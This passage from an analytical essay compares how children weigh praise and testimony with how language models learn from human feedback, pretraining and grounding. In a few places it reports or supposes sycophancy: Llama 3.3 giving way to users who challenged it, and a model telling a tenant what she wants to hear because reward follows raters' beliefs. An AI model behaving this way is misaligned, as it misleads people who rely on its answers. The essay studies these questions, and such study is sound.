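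Llama 3.3 consulted the better forecaster but gave way to nearly every user who challenged it. A preference for accurate sources is therefore not enough to answer the objection that feedback teaches only approval.

A child can also think about who praised her and why, whereas a training score changes a model without the model first judging whether the score was deserved. A model that reasons about its grader can still change which answers it gives, and so which ones earn reward, but it can't control how the score then changes it.

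Developers can do some of this judging for the model. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles for raters. They can extend the designers' judgments about what answers should be like, provide independent evidence about facts, or have the authority to decide what the answers should be. If raters have the authority to decide how formal a chatbot should sound, their approval settles the matter. But their ratings are only evidence on a question of fact, such as whether a lease lets a tenant leave early.

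A preference is stronger evidence when it comes from a more accurate rater. Suppose a lawyer who is right 90 per cent of the time prefers one answer about the lease, while several other raters, each right 60 per cent of the time, prefer the other. If their mistakes are independent, the lawyer's preference multiplies the odds for the first answer by 9, and each of the others divides them by 1.5. Her preference should therefore outweigh those of five other raters (1.5⁵ is about 7.6) but not six (about 11.4). If the others all like answers that agree with the user, their mistakes aren't independent, and her preference should outweigh even more of theirs. If every preference counted equally, two people who disagreed with the lawyer would outweigh her. Einav's five- and six-year-olds did better when they believed the one person who had drawn a picture over a majority who hadn't.

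### Praise for the wrong word

To test whether children can resist rewards they receive themselves, an experimenter would have to praise them for saying something false. Suppose Ruth teaches a group of toddlers that a blue toy is a blicket and a red one is a fendle. Over the next few days, Clara plays a naming game with them. She praises a child warmly whenever the child calls the blue toy a fendle, and says nothing when the child gets it right. Toddlers often mix up new names, so she would have plenty of mistakes to praise. Finally, a stranger who has never praised anyone asks each child to hand over the fendle.

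For half of the children, Clara can see the toys during the game. For the other half, a screen hides the toys from her, and the children know it. The table shows which toy a child should hand over, depending on how the child uses the praise.

| How the child uses Clara's praise | Clara could see the toys | Clara couldn't see the toys |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores it | Red | Red |
| Treats it as evidence about the name | Often blue | Red |
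| Repeats whatever earned it | Often blue | Often blue |

A child who hands over the blue toy only when Clara could see has been misled, but her mistake is reasonable because she is treating praise as testimony. Ordinary preference training is closer to a child who ignores whether Clara could see, since the formula for fitting a reward model has no term for whether the rater could check the answer. The stranger matters too, because a child might say "fendle" to please Clara and still know which toy is which, like the children who agreed with a majority aloud but not when they pointed.

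*Corrective feedback in word learning* concerns the related question of how feedback affects toddlers' guesses about what a new word refers to. If a guess leaves only a weak memory, feedback should easily correct a wrong guess, but praise for a wrong answer should just as easily undo a right one. The experiment with Clara should therefore include names that children have known for months as well as new ones, because a child might give up "blicket" after a little misdirected praise but never give up "spoon". Evidence that feedback can correct mistakes doesn't show how well children would resist praise for making them.

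### Where the first words come from

Selective trust also can't explain how children learn their first words. The girl distrusts Clara for calling a spoon a duck, but she can tell Clara is wrong only because she already knows the word "spoon". If she learned it from someone whose accuracy she had checked, she must have checked that person against other words she knew. She couldn't have checked anyone this way before she knew any words.

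A child can avoid the circle if she can check words against something besides other words. Suppose she hears "ball" while looking at a ball, a cup and a shoe, and later while looking at a ball, a hat and a spoon. Only the ball was there both times. She can narrow down the meaning further by following the speaker's gaze, since people often look at what they are naming. She can then use her guess to predict what will happen. If her father says he'll get the ball and comes back with a cup, her guess may be wrong. She can also test it by asking for the ball and seeing what she gets. None of this requires approval, though it requires most speakers to use words in the usual way.

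A child's early vocabulary doesn't have to be perfect for her to judge speakers by it. Suppose 95 per cent of the names she knows are right. If Ruth names four familiar objects correctly, she has a 19 per cent chance of contradicting the child at least once, but only about a 1 in 2,000 chance of doing so three or more times. Clara, who is always wrong, will contradict the child nearly every time. So a child can start by believing almost everyone and become choosier later.

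Selective trust works less well when most of the people children hear from make the same mistakes. A girl whose whole family believes that bats are birds may think a stranger who says otherwise is unreliable.

Names are also an awkward test of whether children separate truth from social approval, because usage makes a name correct. If every English speaker called the blue toy a fendle, it would be a fendle. So a child who prefers speakers who know the usual word is tracking a fact about how other people talk. Games with hidden stickers are a better test in this respect, because a sticker stays under the red cup even if everyone agrees that it's under the blue one.

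### What pretraining might provide

What models learn from text in pretraining may give them something to check approval against, much as early vocabulary does for a child. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) takes seriously the hypothesis that models represent whether some sentences are true, because tracking truth is useful in so many contexts.

Coelho Mollo and Millière give a reason to expect this in a later version of *The Vector Grounding Problem*. There are far more descriptions than situations, so a network can often predict text more efficiently by representing the situation than by memorising descriptions. They cite Othello-GPT, a network trained only to predict moves in transcripts of the board game Othello, which developed an internal record of the board. When researchers changed this record so that an opponent's piece counted as the current player's own, the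 network's predictions changed to fit the altered board. Coelho Mollo and Millière expect this only in limited domains, because ordinary text is much messier than a game with fixed rules.

A model may represent the truth and still learn not to say it. For example, it could correctly represent what a lease allows but tell the tenant what she wants to hear, because the reward depends on its answers, not on its representations. Knowledge from pretraining also depends on the accuracy of the text. If a misconception is common enough in that text, a model may learn it and then resist an accurate correction, like the girl whose family thinks bats are birds.

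### Transmission and truth

Yiu, Kosoy and Gopnik (2023), in *Transmission Versus Truth, Imitation Versus Innovation*, see a deeper difference between children and models. They compare language models to writing, print and libraries, which pass on what people already know. In contrast, people use perception and causal reasoning to work out what the world is like from the data it provides, and new data can overturn their conclusions. They argue that nothing in the training of language models is designed to do this. They also object to saying that a model "hallucinates" when it makes something up, because this implies that it can otherwise tell true representations from false ones.

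The researchers tested the contrast by asking people and models to choose tools for unusual jobs, such as drawing a circle without a compass. The options were a ruler, which is associated with a compass but wouldn't help, a teapot with a round bottom, which would, and a stove. The 42 children, aged three to seven, chose the useful object 85 per cent of the time, and the 30 adults did so 96 per cent of the time. GPT-4 chose it 76 per cent of the time, and the older text-davinci-003 only 9 per cent. The best model was already within ten points of the children, and models have improved a great deal since 2023, so the results are poor evidence of a fixed limit on what a system can learn from text.

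An earlier version of the paper, *Imitation versus Innovation* (2023), describes a machine that lights up when certain blocks are on it. Four-year-olds found out which blocks worked by trying them. The models of the time struggled to identify those blocks when the researchers described the children's results to them. Some cited the researchers' published papers as the source of their answers. Yiu and colleagues also suspected that human feedback might only remove a model's most obvious mistakes.

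Yiu and colleagues' account supports the argument from selective trust less than it seems to. When the girl accepts Ruth's name for the blue toy, she is learning by transmission, even if she chose Ruth carefully. Children also learn directly from the world, as the toddlers on the sloping walkway and the four-year-olds with the blocks did, and these are better examples of what the account means by seeking truth. Yiu and colleagues also think that children at first accept testimony uncritically and revise it only when other evidence directly contradicts it. Children often copy every step of what an adult does, including steps that have no effect.

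Some AI systems also do more than transmit. Yiu and colleagues say that reinforcement learning systems do something similar to investigating the world when they act on it and build models of it. A language model that is rewarded when its code passes a test is at least closer to these systems than one that learns only to predict text.

Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Bibliotechnism, the Novel Reference Problem, and the Attitudes of LLMs*, raise another problem for the comparison with libraries. They accept that a model's new sentences could inherit their meaning from the human text it learned from. But models can also use new names to refer to new things, and those names have no earlier human use to inherit meaning from. One explanation would be that models, unlike libraries, have beliefs and intentions of their own.

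### Whether feedback can connect a model to the world

Coelho Mollo and Millière are more optimistic about human feedback. They argue that something inside a model can represent a thing in the world if it carries information about that thing and training favoured it because carrying this information helped the model succeed.

A model gets its information about the world through people. *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?* (2024) gives this as a reason to doubt the model's connection to the world, because the people who provide the text and the ratings can easily distort the truth. In a later blog post on *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that people also learn about quarks and ancient cities through long chains of testimony and instruments. The girl likewise learns the word "blicket" through Ruth and still gains knowledge about the toy.

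To show how training could meet the other condition, they imagine judges who compare pairs of answers and always prefer the more truthful one. Training on these choices strengthens whatever inside the model helps it give true answers, so those internal states acquire the function of tracking the world. They can have this function even if the model sometimes makes mistakes, just as an animal that often mistakes a rustling bush for a predator is still representing predators. *Are language models rational?* (2024) goes further and argues that this kind of training can turn a model's representations into beliefs, because truth becomes part of the standard they have to meet.

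A model's internal states can be about leases and still help it give a flattering answer about one. If Coelho Mollo and Millière are right, training on feedback can give a model representations of the world as well as of what people like, but this doesn't tell us which will determine its answer when the two conflict. They explicitly don't claim that models have any conception of truth or falsity.

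Their imaginary judges are also better informed than real ones, who can prefer only what they believe to be true. The more recent *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* argues on these grounds that fine-tuning directs a model's representations towards human beliefs instead of the world. Ruyant's *What do Large Language Models Represent?* similarly argues that models represent a class of appropriate language that their makers have defined, rather than representing the world directly.

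Suppose raters care only about truth and are right about 95 answers in 100. A model that always gave the true answer would satisfy them 95 times, and one that always gave the answer they believed would satisfy them 100 times. The reward slightly favours matching the raters' beliefs, but only because of the five cases where they are wrong. How much a model learns from those cases probably depends on how predictable the mistakes are. A popular misconception about leases is easy to learn because many raters share it and it appears in the training text, but a tired rater's slip is almost impossible to predict, so a model would do better to give the true answer there.

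A child who learned only from her mother's approval would pick up her mother's misconceptions in the same way. But children also drop things, reach for them and ask for them by name, and the results don't depend only on what their mothers believe. Some AI systems now get similar feedback. In their post, Coelho Mollo and Millière describe robot models that learn from images, language and records of movement, so that training favours internal states that help the robot's actions succeed. Wojciech Kryszak objected in the comments that people still judge what counts as success. They do, but choosing picking up a cup as the goal doesn't determine whether the robot achieves it.
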